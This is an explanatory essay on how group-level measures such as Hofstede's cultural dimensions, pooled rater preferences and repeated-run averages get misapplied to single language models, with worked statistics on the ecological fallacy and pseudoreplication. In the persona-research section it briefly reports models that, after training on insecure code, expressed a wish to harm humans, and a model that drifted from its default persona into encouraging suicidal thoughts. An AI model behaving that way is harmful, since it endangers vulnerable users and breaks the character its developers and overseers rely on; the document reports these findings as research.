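# Level-of-analysis errors when population measures are applied to single AI systems

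## Groups, individuals and the ecological fallacy

A level-of-analysis error occurs when someone treats a finding about groups as a fact about an individual, or draws a conclusion about a group from a study of individuals. Social scientists have argued over such errors since the 1930s, mostly in research on city districts, states and nations. The same errors can occur in AI alignment, the field that tries to make AI systems act as people intend, because many of its measures were originally measures of populations.

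Some claims about AI systems take a quantity defined on many people and attach it to one system. Examples are that a chatbot "has low power distance", that a model "has learned human preferences", and that a system "beats the average human". Power distance, roughly how far people accept unequal power, is a score that the Dutch psychologist Geert Hofstede gave to countries based on averaged survey answers. "Human preferences" usually means the pooled choices of many raters, who often disagree with one another. The average human's score is a mean over the people who took a test, and possibly none of them scored exactly that. Applying such quantities to a single system isn't automatically wrong, but it needs a justification.

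The systems in question are mostly large language models, which are networks of adjustable numbers called weights. Developers first train a model to predict the next word or piece of a word in an enormous body of text, using an algorithm that adjusts the weights to make the correct continuation more likely. The trained model can continue almost any text plausibly but does not reliably answer questions or follow instructions, so developers adjust it further. In one common method, people called annotators pick the better of two answers, over many pairs. Developers fit a second model, the reward model, to those choices so that it can score any answer, and then change the language model's weights to make high-scoring answers more likely. To test the finished model, evaluators send it prompts, such as exam questions or survey items, and record its answers. The software usually picks each word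 by a weighted random draw, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Evaluators therefore often repeat a prompt many times, sometimes with altered wording, and report an average or a percentage, so even a single model's score is often a summary of many runs.

The level of analysis is the kind of thing a claim is about, such as a person, a country, one model or a set of models. The unit of analysis is whatever counts as one case in the dataset, which need not be the respondent. Hofstede surveyed 117,000 people but averaged their answers by nation, so his analysis rests on 53 cases, as Smith (2002) points out in *Levels of Analysis in Cross-Cultural Psychology*. Such averages are aggregates, as are percentages and any other numbers that summarise many individuals. A construct is an unobserved property that a test or survey is meant to measure, such as individualism or extraversion.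 When researchers have defined or measured a construct only through aggregates, it is a population construct, and it is an open question whether a single respondent has any amount of it.

### Robinson's census figures

The standard demonstration that levels matter is the sociologist Robinson's 1950 paper *Ecological Correlations and the Behavior of Individuals*, which used data from the 1930 US census. Scores of studies at the time, on topics such as crime, voting and birth rates, correlated percentages across areas. The researchers mostly wanted to learn about individuals but had data only on areas. Robinson called a correlation between the properties of persons an individual correlation, and one between the percentages or averages of groups an ecological correlation. (A correlation ranges from −1 to +1. At +1 two quantities rise together in a perfect straight line, at −1 one falls in a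 perfect straight line as the other rises, and at 0 there is no linear relation.) Robinson asked whether the ecological correlation could be used in place of the individual one.

The census had data on race and illiteracy for both individuals and areas. Among the 97 million people aged ten and over, about 16% of Black Americans and under 3% of white Americans could not read and write. The gap was large, but most people in both groups were literate, and the correlation across individuals was only 0.203. Robinson then computed the percentage Black and the percentage illiterate for each state and for each of the Census Bureau's nine divisions.

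| | Across persons | Across states | Across nine divisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Being Black and being illiterate | 0.203 | 0.773 | 0.946 |
| Being foreign-born and being illiterate | 0.118 | −0.526 | −0.619 |

For birthplace even the sign changes. About 10% of foreign-born residents were illiterate against 3% of the native-born, so the correlation across persons was positive. Yet the states with more immigrants had less illiteracy. The explanation, as Grenness (2012), in *Hofstede Revisited*, retells it, is that immigrants tended to live in regions where the native-born were relatively literate. Anyone with only the state percentages would have concluded that immigrants read better than natives. (Te Grotenhuis, Eisinga and Subramanian found in 2011 that Robinson had used the wrong state data, and moved the −0.526 to −0.46, which leaves the reversal in place.)

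Robinson explains how this is possible with a two-by-two table. Of New England's 6.7 million residents aged ten and over, 76,000 were Black and 244,000 were illiterate. Those totals determine the two percentages used in the ecological correlation, but not how many people were both Black and illiterate. The true number was about 4,000, but it could have been anywhere from zero to 76,000 without moving New England's point on the scatter plot. The individual correlation depends on that number. Robinson concluded that ecological correlations cannot validly replace individual ones.

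*Individuals are not small groups, II* (Kurz, 2019) reports that the psychologist E. L. Thorndike had made the same argument in 1939 and that the sociologist Hanan Selvin named the error the ecological fallacy in 1958. *Further evidence of a longstanding principle of statistics* (Gelman, 2011) cites the episode as evidence that whatever a statistician does, somebody in psychometrics did it long before.

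Thorndike's illustration is cleaner than the census because Thorndike made up the data. It gives an intelligence score and a measure of living space for each sample resident of an imaginary city with twelve districts. In *The ecologocal fallacy* [sic], Kurz recomputed the correlations. The correlation is exactly 0 within every district, 0.45 across all residents pooled together, and 0.91 between the district averages. So despite the strong correlation between district averages, knowing that one resident has more living space than a neighbour in the same district does not help in guessing which of them has the higher score.

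### Why the numbers differ

Covariance is the quantity underneath a correlation. To get it, take each person's distance from the overall mean on $x$, multiply it by the same person's distance from the overall mean on $y$, and average the products. Now put the people into groups. A person's distance from the overall mean is the distance from the group's mean plus the group mean's distance from the overall one. Multiply this out, add up over everyone, and the mixed terms cancel, because distances from a group's own mean sum to zero inside that group. Two pieces remain:

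$$\sum_{g}\sum_{i \in g}(x_i-\bar x)(y_i-\bar y)=\sum_g n_g(\bar x_g-\bar x)(\bar y_g-\bar y)+\sum_g\sum_{i\in g}(x_i-\bar x_g)(y_i-\bar y_g)$$

Here $n_g$ is the number of people in group $g$, and a bar marks a mean. The first term on the right is the between-group part, which involves only group means. The second is the within-group part, about which the group means carry no information.

Nine points are enough to show that the relationship between groups can have the opposite sign to the relationship within them. Group 1 has the points (1,3), (2,2) and (3,1), group 2 has (3,5), (4,4) and (5,3), and group 3 has (5,7), (6,6) and (7,5). The group means are (2,2), (4,4) and (6,6), which lie on a rising straight line, but within each group $y$ drops by one whenever $x$ goes up by one.

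| | Between groups | Within groups | All nine points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sum of squared distances, $x$ | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sum of squared distances, $y$ | 24 | 6 | 30 |
| Sum of products | 24 | −6 | 18 |
| Correlation | +1 | −1 | +0.6 |

The correlation in each column is the sum of products divided by the square root of the product of the two sums of squares. Each correlation is the correct answer to a different question, so "what is the correlation between $x$ and $y$?" has no single answer until the level of analysis is specified.

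Robinson's general formula connects the three. Write $\eta_x^2$ for the share of the variance in $x$ that lies between groups, and $\eta_y^2$ for the same share in $y$. With $r$ for the correlation over all individuals, $r_e$ for the ecological one and $r_w$ for the pooled one inside groups, the formula can be rearranged as:

$$r=\eta_x\eta_y\,r_e+\sqrt{1-\eta_x^2}\,\sqrt{1-\eta_y^2}\;r_w$$

In the nine-point example both shares are 24/30, or 0.8, so $r$ = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × (−1) = 0.6. The example favors the group means because most of its variation is between groups. In surveys of values, much less of it is. *Fashion Founded on a Flaw* (McSweeney, 2013) quotes Hofstede's own estimate that nationality accounts for 4.2% of the variance in individuals' answers. If that share held for two survey items, a perfect correlation between the country averages would add only 0.042 to the correlation across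 persons, and everything else would come from differences among people in the same country.

The formula also explains why the ecological correlations in the census table grow as the areas get bigger. When small areas merge, averaging removes more of the variation among people. The between-group shares shrink, and dividing by smaller shares raises $r_e$. The correlation inside the areas also rises, which lowers $r_e$, but Robinson found that the shrinking shares have the larger effect. A comment under Gelman's post describes a similar result for elections from Lupia and McCue (1990). Once a voting district holds more than about two hundred people, the correlation across districts between a group's size and a candidate's vote almost always exceeds the actual difference in support between that group and everyone else. A very high correlation between averages is therefore weak evidence of a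 strong relation between individuals.

When real relations differ between levels, it is usually because different causes vary at each level. Smith reports that job satisfaction is higher in more individualistic countries, while within Hong Kong, workers with more collectivist values are more satisfied. Individualistic countries tend to be rich, and rich countries have better pay and equipment. Those conditions vary much less within one city, so getting on with colleagues can account for more of the difference in satisfaction. Smith's other example comes from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz's value surveys. People who treat authority as a guiding principle in life tend not to treat humility as one, but nations that rate authority highly also rate humility highly, presumably because a culture built on rank needs both people who command and people who defer.

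### The ecological fallacy and its neighbours

The ecological fallacy is inferring something about individuals from a relationship or an average established only for groups. A textbook's *Appendix F* distinguishes the two cases. One is to assume that a member shares a group's trait, such as concluding that Sally likes *Star Wars* because most people do. The other is to assume that a relationship between groups also holds between individuals, which is harder to spot because the argument doesn't mention a particular person.

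The version about traits can also be more misleading than it seems. Suppose four members of a five-person team score 40 on a test and the fifth scores 95, while everyone on a rival team scores 50. The first team has the higher average, 51 against 50, but four of its five members score lower than everyone on the rival team.

A fallacious inference can still reach a true conclusion. Grenness makes this point about Norwegian managers, who by several accounts do hold the values that Norway's national score would suggest. The national score couldn't have established that they do. Taras and Steel (2009), in *Beyond Hofstede*, go further and complain that researchers treat every inference between levels as forbidden, when group and individual analyses usually give similar results. That may well be true for many pairs of variables, but it doesn't identify the exceptions, and the birthplace figures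 looked no more suspicious than the race figures until somebody checked the data on individuals.

The fallacy of division, an older term from logic, is the assumption that what is true of a whole is true of its parts. McSweeney treats it as another name for the ecological fallacy. The two overlap, but division needs no statistics or average. McSweeney's own example, which goes back to the sociologist George Zito, is a hung jury, which is indecisive as a body but may be unable to agree because its members are all very decisive. "Indecisive" describes how the jurors' votes fit together, not the average of their individual indecision. The ecological fallacy proper starts from data on groups and goes wrong because those data lack the within-group component.

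The jury example also illustrates a distinction between level errors and structure errors, which McSweeney takes from the psychologists Van de Vijver and Poortinga. A level error carries a score from one level to another, as when a country scores 30 and a citizen is therefore assumed to score 30. A structure error carries over the concept itself to a level where it doesn't apply. Better measurement can fix a wrong score, but it can't help if there is nothing at that level to measure. Hofstede, Bond and Luk (1993) encountered the structural problem in *Individual Perceptions of Organizational Cultures*. They took a survey of 20 organisational units in Denmark and the Netherlands, removed the differences between units, and looked for dimensions in the remaining differences between individuals. They found six dimensions of values and six of perceived practices, all entirely different from the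 ones that had described the organisations, even though the respondents and the questionnaire were the same. A report that a chatbot has low power distance therefore raises two questions: whether the number is right, and whether power distance is a property that a single respondent of any kind can have.

People often confuse the ecological fallacy with Simpson's paradox, in which an association weakens, vanishes or reverses once an analyst takes a third variable into account. In the nine-point example, the overall correlation is +0.6, but the correlation within each group is −1. Kurz calls the ecological fallacy something of a special case of the paradox. However, Simpson's paradox is a pattern that exists in data whether or not anyone draws a conclusion from it, while the ecological fallacy is an error in reasoning. A person can make that error even when no association reverses, as in Thorndike's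 city, where the relation is absent within the districts. The remedies also differ, because an analyst facing Simpson's paradox typically has individual records to split into groups, whereas a reader of group averages typically does not.

The atomistic fallacy is the reverse error, inferring something about a group from facts about individuals. For example, a jury of twelve decisive people can still be indecisive. McSweeney's lecture slides (2013) give the crude example of concluding that all husbands beat their wives because one man does. A subtler form is the belief that individual data are always better. *The individualistic fallacy, ecological studies and instrumental variables*, an epidemiology paper, calls this belief "individualistic primacy" and describes it as a by-product of the warnings since Robinson. Those who hold it think associations between individuals are intrinsically more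 truthful than associations between groups. But a country's average may be the right number for a question about that country.

Some writers, including Taras and Steel, also call the atomistic fallacy the "reverse ecological fallacy". Hofstede used that phrase more narrowly, for comparing cultures on an index built for individuals. Schwartz found that valuing authority and valuing humility are negatively related across persons but positively related across nations. A psychologist studying individuals might therefore reasonably build a scale that adds points for valuing authority and subtracts points for valuing humility. If the scale were used to compare nations, a country high on both values would score in the middle, next to a country low on both. "Atomistic fallacy" is the safer term because it has only one meaning.

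A group can also consist of one person's behaviour on many occasions, and a correlation between people does not establish the correlation within each person. Kurz borrows an example from the methodologist Ellen Hamaker. Across typists, speed goes with accuracy, because practised typists are both faster and more careful, but any one typist makes more typos when hurrying. Kurz simulated 50 typists on 50 occasions each. The correlation between speed and errors was −0.70 across typists on a single occasion, while the correlations within individual typists, over their 50 occasions, clustered around +0.3. The same applies to language models. If evaluators tested forty models once each and found that the ones with longer answers made fewer mistakes, they would have learned something about how models differ, but not whether a given model makes fewer mistakes when a user asks it for longer answers.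 To find that out, they would have to prompt that one model repeatedly at different lengths.

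## What counts as an individual when the subject is a language model

Fifty tests of one typist clearly measure one individual, but with a language model it's less obvious what the individual is. There are at least four candidates. It could be the trained weights, which a company copies onto many machines; an instance, which is one running conversation or agent; a persona, which is a character the model takes on in its answers; or just the distribution of answers that the weights produce over many prompts and random draws. The sentence "the model values honesty" means something different in each case.

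| Candidate | What "the model values honesty" would mean | Evidence that bears on it |
|---|---|---|
| The weights | Honest answers prevail under almost any prompt, even one that calls for a dishonest character | Tests over very varied prompts, and measurements of the network's internal activity |
| One instance | This conversation is honest and will stay that way | The transcript so far, and later turns of the same conversation |
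| One persona | A certain character, such as the default assistant, is honest wherever it appears | Answers from many conversations, with a check that the character is active in them |
| The distribution of answers | A stated share of answers is honest, over a stated range of prompts and settings | Repeated sampling from that range |

Philosophers debate the related question of whether any of these candidates could be a mind. Beckmann and Butlin (2026) point out in *Where is the Mind?* that this question arises even for people who don't believe in machine minds. Anyone who attributes beliefs to a chatbot as a useful fiction still has to decide which outputs belong to the same believer.

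The philosopher David Chalmers rejects the weights as the individual for three reasons. They are an abstract function that need not run anywhere, they don't change during a conversation, and they produce very different behaviour in different contexts. The last reason matters most for measurement, because weights that can produce both honest and deceptive characters have no obvious honesty score. Hardware is also a poor candidate, since a server in New York may process one message and a server in Texas the next, and a single chip may handle many conversations at once. That leaves what Beckmann and Butlin call the virtual instance, the model as it runs on one conversation, wherever the computing happens.

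Jonathan Birch, another philosopher, doubts that even an instance remains a single individual over time, because each step inherits only the transcript and the same weights. Beckmann and Butlin reply that each step inherits far more through attention, the mechanism by which a network draws on what it computed at earlier words. In Meta's Llama 3 70B, the prediction at the 101st word or word fragment draws on 64,000 streams of 128 numbers each. Birch could answer that if those numbers were deleted, the model could use the same weights to recompute them all from the transcript.

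Survey-style research seldom makes claims about a single conversation, so this dispute mostly doesn't affect it. Beckmann and Butlin add a candidate more relevant to such research, which groups together all the stretches of conversation in which one model is running the same persona. This seems close to what people mean when they say that Claude or ChatGPT values something. *This Is So Claude!* (2026) expresses doubt that the everyday notion of an AI has anything to do with persona regions inside a network. It also mentions other framings, including the collective of instances, the lineage of versions and the larger system built around a model.

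### Many perspectives or one character

The choice between these candidates would matter little in practice if answers hardly changed with the prompt. Kovač, Sawayama and colleagues (2023) tested this on a March 2023 version of ChatGPT in *Large Language Models as Superpositions of Cultural Perspectives*. They gave it questionnaires on ten personal values and on Hofstede's six cultural dimensions, each time in a context unrelated to values. The context was a chat about chess or grammar, the opening paragraph of a Wikipedia article on jazz or reggae, or a layout that turned the question into Python or C++ code. They repeated each questionnaire with 50 random orderings of the answer options to average out any bias toward a particular position, such as option A.

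Chat topic and text format significantly shifted all ten values and all six dimensions. For instance, C++ formatting lowered the benevolence score compared with ordinary chat. The music paragraphs shifted all but one of the values and all but two of the dimensions.

Kovač and colleagues conclude that a model is better described as a "superposition of perspectives" than as an individual, with each prompt drawing out one perspective. They prefer this to calling it a population of characters because a perspective need not belong to anybody; even a log file has one. On this view, "the model values benevolence" is incomplete without a specified context.

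Many of these shifts were larger than those psychologists have found in people over eight years of early adulthood, though a statistically significant shift can be small and the experiment used only one model, which is now old. *Beyond Instrumental and Substitutive Paradigms* (2026) similarly treats cultural patterns in outputs as regularities of a trained system, not as internalised values. There is also newer evidence that test format matters a great deal. Didenko, Shabanova and colleagues (2026), in *GYROval*, cite a study that compared models' answers to a values questionnaire with their free-text completions of everyday situations. The median rank correlation within the same model was 0.04, so a model's questionnaire answers barely predicted its completions.

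The opposing view starts from post-training, the adjustment developers make after a network has learned to predict text. Marks, Lindsey and Olah (2026) argue in *The Persona Selection Model* that a network first learns to simulate a great many characters, and that post-training then refines one of them, the Assistant. On this view, values belong to the Assistant rather than the network, much as a character in a novel can be greedy when the author isn't.

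Some of Marks and colleagues' evidence comes from odd side effects of training. Models trained to write insecure code also began to express a wish to harm humans, but this didn't happen when the training prompts explicitly requested insecure code. The difference is puzzling if training only instils habits, but it makes sense if each training example is evidence about what sort of character the Assistant is. Marks and colleagues are unsure how much of a model's behaviour the Assistant accounts for.

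Developers can also shape the character on purpose. Maiya, Bartsch and colleagues (2025) published a method for this in *Open Character Training* and found that it worked better than instructions in the prompt.

Lu, Gallagher and colleagues (2026) conclude in *The Assistant Axis* that post-training "only loosely tethers" a model to its default character. They had three open models play 275 roles and recorded the average internal activity for each role. The main direction of variation was nearly the same in all three models, and the default Assistant sat close to one end of it. Coding and how-to questions kept the models near that end. Emotionally vulnerable users, or requests that the model reflect on its own workings, tended to move them away, and in one simulated conversation Llama 3.3 70B ended up encouraging suicidal thoughts.

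The two views are closer than their metaphors suggest, since both allow for many characters in one set of weights. They differ on how easily an ordinary prompt displaces the usual one. *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) defines a persona as whatever traits, values and style persist across one speaker's documents. Its behaviour may vary with the situation, but its values have to stay the same. By that standard, a drop in measured benevolence caused by C++ formatting means either that the persona changed or that the questionnaire wasn't measuring its values.

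Comparisons between models seem to be more stable than individual scores. Didenko and colleagues gave twenty models scenarios that each had two legitimate options, and varied the role, topic, language and sampling randomness. Scores moved by more than 20% of the scale, but the rank order of the models stayed mostly the same. A claim that one model leans more secular than another can therefore remain true after a change of prompt that would invalidate the claim that the first model is "60% secular".

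### A model is not a member of the group

Suppose 70% of annotators prefer the shorter of two answers. Concluding from this that Maria, one of the annotators, prefers it is the ecological fallacy, although the conclusion has a 70% chance of being right if she was picked at random. Concluding that a language model prefers the shorter answer is a different inference. The model was not one of the annotators, so the 70% doesn't give the probability that this conclusion is right.

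If a country's mean score is $\mu$ and its citizens' scores have variance $\sigma^2$, guessing $\mu$ for a random citizen gives an average squared error of $\sigma^2$. For an outsider whose score is $m$, the squared error is $(m-\mu)^2$, and no amount of data on citizens limits how large that can be. A language model is an outsider to every nation, so applying a national figure to it changes both the level, from group to individual, and the population, from people to something else. This is more like predicting a Peruvian's answers from Norway's average than predicting a Norwegian's, with the further problem that the questionnaire was designed for people.

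Models are connected to these groups, since people wrote the training text and annotators made choices that shaped the answers, but this influence doesn't make a model a member of any group, and its strength has to be measured. Luther and Brown (2025), in *The American Ghost in the Machine*, gave Hofstede's survey to eight models, including two from the Chinese company DeepSeek. With no country mentioned in the prompt, DeepSeek's models were the furthest of all from China's scores, by over 40 points per dimension on average, and closest to those of the United States. Luther and Brown's method has its own problems, but its results for DeepSeek's models were very different from the scores they would have been given if they had simply been assigned China's.

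The remedy also differs. A researcher worried about the ecological fallacy can collect data on individual members of the group, but more data on Norwegians or annotators won't help with a model. Researchers have to test the model itself, then show that the test relates to its construct in the same way for models as for people.

### Fifty runs are not fifty respondents

Luther and Brown did test the models themselves, giving each of the eight the 24-question survey under seven conditions: one with no country mentioned and six with an instruction naming China, France, India, Iran, Japan or the United States. They treat each of the 56 combinations of model and condition as a population. Hofstede recommends 50 respondents per population, so they ran the survey 50 times per combination and put the average answers into the formulas Hofstede uses for countries. They also set the temperature, which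 controls how random a model's choice of words is, to its maximum to get the variety of answers expected from a human population.

In a companion study, *DeepSeek's WEIRD Behavior*, Luther and Brown (2025) used 20 runs per population, Hofstede's minimum. They reworded the questions so that the models would answer them, changing "Do you feel" to "Does the average person feel". Each run is therefore a claim about a population, an estimate of what a typical person would say, but the analysis counts it as one respondent's opinion.

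Variation in a model's answers that comes from temperature is not variation among people. Suppose that at the normal setting a model answers "agree" nine times out of ten and "disagree" once. Doubling the temperature replaces the odds of agreement with their square root, so they fall from 9:1 to 3:1. Disagreement rises from 10% to 25% because the experimenter changed a setting, not because more individuals disagree.

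It isn't clear that the runs are whole questionnaires. In the 50-run study, every question had its own random seed (the number that fixes the random draws), with up to 8,400 seeds for each model. If each question was also asked in a fresh conversation, as that numbering suggests, then nothing connects the answers within a run, and an analyst could shuffle them between runs without losing information. Shuffling answers between fifty people would lose information, because each person's answers are related to one another.

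Repeated runs are fine for measuring a model's average answer to a given prompt at a given temperature. *The psychophysics of affect in large language models* (2026) counts 60 "LLM-participants" per model, and halving that number raised the standard errors (the typical size of the chance error in an estimate) by a factor of roughly $\sqrt{2}$, as it would with independent draws. Repeated runs are not enough to support claims about something wider, such as models in general, other wordings of the question, or a population comparable to Japan's.

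Counting repeated measurements of one thing as measurements of many things is called pseudoreplication. Lin (2025), in *A validity-guided workflow for robust large language model research in psychology*, compares it to a reading experiment, where one participant who reads 40 sentences supplies 40 observations but is still one participant. The cost is easy to calculate. Suppose $n$ answers each have variance $\sigma^2$ and any two of them have correlation $\rho$. The variance of their average is the sum of $n$ variances and $n(n-1)$ covariances, divided by $n^2$:

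$$\mathrm{Var}(\bar y)=\frac{n\sigma^2+n(n-1)\rho\sigma^2}{n^2}=\frac{\sigma^2}{n}\,\bigl[1+\rho(n-1)\bigr]$$

The survey statistician Leslie Kish called the bracket the design effect. Dividing $n$ by it gives the number of independent answers that would produce an equally precise average. For 50 runs correlated at 0.9, the design effect is 1 + 0.9 × 49 = 45.1, so the runs are equivalent to 50/45.1, or about 1.1, independent answers. More runs barely help, because this number can never exceed $1/\rho$.

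| Correlation between runs | 50 runs are worth | Unlimited runs are worth |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50 | no limit |
| 0.1 | 8.5 | 10 |
| 0.5 | 2.0 | 2 |
| 0.9 | 1.1 | 1.1 |

The 0.9 is only an illustration. A researcher can't estimate $\rho$ from one model answering one prompt, because $\rho$ is the share of total variance that lies between models, or between prompts, depending on what the claim is meant to generalise over. Lin also warns against interpreting $\rho$ as in a human survey, because with repeated runs it reflects sampling randomness, not real differences within a population. Raising the temperature adds noise within each model and so lowers $\rho$. The runs then look more like a sample of separate people, but the average is no more precise.

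The 56 populations aren't independent of each other either, as they come from only eight models.

Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, applies the same reasoning to test scores. Many tests contain groups of related questions, such as several about one passage. On DROP, a reading-comprehension test, accounting for these groups raised the standard error to 1.34 points, from the 0.44 Miller got by treating every question as independent.

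Miller also calculates how much repetition helps. If a model answers each question several times, the analyst should average the scores for each question, then compute the standard error across those averages rather than across all the answers pooled together. In an example with right-or-wrong scores and evenly spread difficulty, two answers per question reduce the variance of the final score by a third, and six reduce it by five ninths. Unlimited repetition would reduce it by only two thirds, because the remaining variance comes from which questions are on the test. Didenko and colleagues cite a calculation in which going from 1 run to 20 raised a reliability coefficient only from 0.347 to 0.365. Adding more questions, wordings and orders of the answer options is usually a better use of a budget than adding runs.

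*Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace* (2026) counts a prompt, its paraphrases and every answer to them as a single unit. For one of its measurements, counting each answer separately would have inflated the effective sample size more than a hundredfold.

### Another meaning of "ecological fallacy"

Some language-modelling researchers use "ecological fallacy" for a problem closer to pseudoreplication. In *Addressing the Ecological Fallacy in Larger LMs with Human Context*, Soni, Kunjadiya and colleagues (2026) use the term for the assumption that texts by the same person are independent of one another. Ordinary training treats such texts as independent because it shuffles documents and ignores who wrote them. This error does not involve applying a group average to an individual, and the individual in question is the human author, not the model.

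Soni and colleagues tried to fix this in Llama 3.1 8B, a fairly small open model, by letting it process a text together with the author's other texts. In one approach, they included those texts during fine-tuning, which is further training for a particular task. In the other, they first continued the model's general next-word training on the collected writings of about 118,000 authors. The tasks were to predict a review's star rating, a tweet's stance or sentiment, and a blogger's occupation or age. The scores below are weighted F1, a measure of classification accuracy with a maximum of 100, except for age, where they are correlations between predicted and true age.

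| Task | Fine-tuned on separate texts | Fine-tuned with the author's other texts | The same, after continued training on authors |
|---|---|---|---|
| Film reviews | 66.4 | 67.5 | 67.1 |
| Business reviews | 70.9 | 74.4 | 73.4 |
| Book reviews | 65.3 | 69.2 | 69.4 |
| Electronics reviews | 65.3 | 68.8 | 68.2 |
| Stance | 71.4 | 69.1 | 70.8 |
| Sentiment | 76.4 | 76.1 | 75.3 |
| Occupation | 52.5 | 52.3 | 57.5 |
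| Age | 0.882 | 0.916 | 0.916 |

The author's other texts clearly helped with reviews and age. For occupation, they helped only after the continued training, although fine-tuning alone raised the score by about five points in two repeats with different random seeds. Stance and sentiment didn't improve, possibly because few of those tweets came with earlier writing by the same author.

Soni and colleagues also left the network unchanged and trained only a simple classifier on its internal representations. In that setting, adding the author's texts to ordinary Llama made all six review and tweet tasks worse, while the version with continued training beat ordinary Llama on all eight tasks. Some of that gain came from the extra data, since a model trained on the same texts separately did even better on stance and sentiment. Putting the author's texts into the prompt of a chat version of Llama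 gave mixed results. All of these results come from one model family. The continued training adjusted only about 0.17% of the model's parameters, so the results may understate what full training on authors would do.

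## National value dimensions scored on one model

Several research groups have given language models a questionnaire designed for comparing nations, computed the scores as they would for a country, and concluded, for example, that a model is culturally American. The meaning of such a score depends on how researchers constructed the dimensions.

### Where Hofstede's dimensions came from

Hofstede's respondents were employees of IBM's national subsidiaries. Trained as a psychologist, he first analysed their answers across individuals. In an essay for BBVA OpenMind, he recalls struggling with this for a long time before finding that the data made far more sense when he compared countries' mean answers.

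Hofstede's original power distance scale combined how often employees were afraid to disagree with managers, how they said their own boss made decisions, and what kind of boss they preferred. He treated the three as one dimension because countries with a high average on one tended to have high averages on the others. Work of this kind eventually produced six dimensions: power distance, individualism, masculinity (roughly, how much a society stresses achievement and separate gender roles), uncertainty avoidance (discomfort with ambiguous situations), long-term orientation, and indulgence (freedom to enjoy life).

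Considerable evidence suggests that the country scores measure something. Hofstede counted more than 400 significant correlations between the first five dimensions and other data. For example, power distance correlates with income inequality and political violence, and individualism with national wealth. But like the scores themselves, these correlations are at the country level.

In his essay, Hofstede calls applying the dimensions to individuals "a common error" and identifies it as Robinson's ecological fallacy. Questions that correlate strongly across country means usually don't correlate across individuals, and sometimes the relation reverses. In *VSM 2013 now also in Slovenian* (2018), his son and co-author, Gert Jan Hofstede, pleaded with readers to spread the message that the current questionnaire, the Values Survey Module 2013, is "*not* an individual-level questionnaire". In *Comparative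 Culturology and Cross-Cultural Psychology* (2024), Minkov, Vignoles and colleagues treat comparing societies and studying how culture shapes individual minds as two research traditions with profoundly different principles, and complain that researchers keep mixing them up.

McSweeney (2002) criticised the country scores themselves as too deterministic and based on a flawed method. A standard complaint is that employees of one company can't represent a nation. Hofstede (2002) replied that the surveys measured differences between national cultures, so any functionally equivalent samples would do. That defence is reasonable, but anyone who relies on it can't also claim that a single country's score means something by itself. According to an encyclopedia entry on *Geert Hofstede*, Brewer and Venaik recommend that management researchers and trainers stop using the scores because readers so easily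 take them for facts about individuals.

The defence also depends on matched samples, meaning groups of respondents alike in every measurable respect except nationality. Hofstede's 2013 article *Replicating and Extending Cross-National Value Studies* describes a comparison between unmatched samples. Two researchers gave an Arabic version of the questionnaire to 329 students from seven Arab societies, all at one university in the United Arab Emirates. They reported being surprised that the average scores didn't agree with Hofstede's scores for the Arabic-speaking region, which came from 141 IBM employees around 1970. Hofstede answered that agreement would have been the surprising result, since students and IBM staff differ in much more than the date of the survey. He considered the comparison among the seven groups of students more or less valid because those groups were matched. He added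 that new samples usually replicate the differences between countries but not the published scores.

### The Inglehart–Welzel map

The political scientists Ronald Inglehart and Christian Welzel built a second set of national dimensions from the World Values Survey, which polls adults in more than 100 societies. They used ten indicators, including the importance of God, national pride, trust in other people and whether abortion can be justified. Factor analysis, which replaces many correlated answers with a few weighted sums, reduced these to two axes. One runs from traditional to secular values and the other from survival to self-expression values. Together they account for more than 70% of the differences between countries on the ten indicators. A country's point on the map is the average position of its respondents.

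Tao and colleagues (2024) asked five of OpenAI's GPT models the same questions, instructing them to answer as an average human being. They then placed the answers on the map using the weights from the human data. All five models landed near English-speaking and Protestant European countries.

We can compute a model's position on this map as we would an individual respondent's, but interpreting it is difficult. A country's point is an average over thousands of widely scattered people, whereas a model's point comes from a single source. Landing near Sweden's average doesn't make a model similar to most Swedes, and plenty of Americans would land there too.

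### Working out a power distance score

The 2013 questionnaire has four questions for each of Hofstede's dimensions, all with answers numbered from 1 to 5. The power distance questions below follow the wording in Gerlach and Eriksson's *Measuring Cultural Dimensions* (2021).

| Number | Question, shortened | Answer 1 | Answer 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 02 | In an ideal job, how important is a boss you can respect? | Of utmost importance | Of very little or no importance |
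| 07 | How important is it that your boss consults you on decisions about your work? | Of utmost importance | Of very little or no importance |
| 20 | In your experience, how often are subordinates afraid to contradict their boss? | Never | Always |
| 23 | Should organisations avoid giving a subordinate two bosses at all cost? | Strongly agree | Strongly disagree |

With $m_{07}$ for the sample's mean answer to question 07, and so on, the index is:

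$$\mathrm{PDI}=35\,(m_{07}-m_{02})+25\,(m_{20}-m_{23})+C$$

Suppose a model answers "very important" (2) to both questions about an ideal job, "sometimes" (3) to the one about fear, and "agree" (2) to the one about two bosses. The index is then 35 × 0 + 25 × 1 + $C$, or 25 + $C$. If the constant $C$ is zero, the score falls between New Zealand (22) and Ireland (28) on the country list in LibreTexts' *Hofstedes dimensions of culture theory*, which runs from Austria (11) to Malaysia (104).

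If the model instead rated being consulted one step differently, as "of moderate importance", its index would rise by 35 points to 60, the score of Greece and South Korea. A one-step change on the question about two bosses, from "agree" to "undecided", would instead lower the index by 25 points to zero, below every country on the list. A single respondent's index can range from −240 to +240 before the constant is added.

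In a sample of 50 people, one person moving one step changes a mean by only 0.02, and the index by 0.7 or 0.5 points. The formula uses large weights to spread country means, which differ by fractions of a step, over a convenient scale. Running one model 50 times doesn't provide the same protection, because a change of wording that moves one run by a step may well move all of them.

Researchers also choose the constant themselves. *CulFiT* (2025) explains that they can use it to fit scores into the range from 0 to 100 or to anchor new data to Hofstede's old dataset. The model's original answers are therefore compatible with almost any nationality. China's score in the table comes from *Cultural Value Differences of LLMs* (2024).

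| Constant | The model's score | Country with that score |
|---|---|---|
| −14 | 11 | Austria |
| 15 | 40 | United States |
| 43 | 68 | France |
| 55 | 80 | China |

Asseri and Asseri (2026) point out in *Calibrated to Whom?* that nobody has reported the constants behind the published country scores, so the distance from a model to a country has no determinate value. A researcher free to choose a constant for each of the six dimensions could make a model's scores match any country's exactly.

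Many tests of models report this kind of distance. *CulFiT* measures cultural understanding by the straight-line distance between a model's six scores and the published ones, and Luther and Brown add up the absolute differences. The choice of constant can even change which of two models is closer to the published scores. Suppose that, before the constant is added, model A has 10 points and model B has 30, and the country's published score is 40. B is closer with a constant of 0, but a constant of 25 raises the scores to 35 and 55, which makes A closer.

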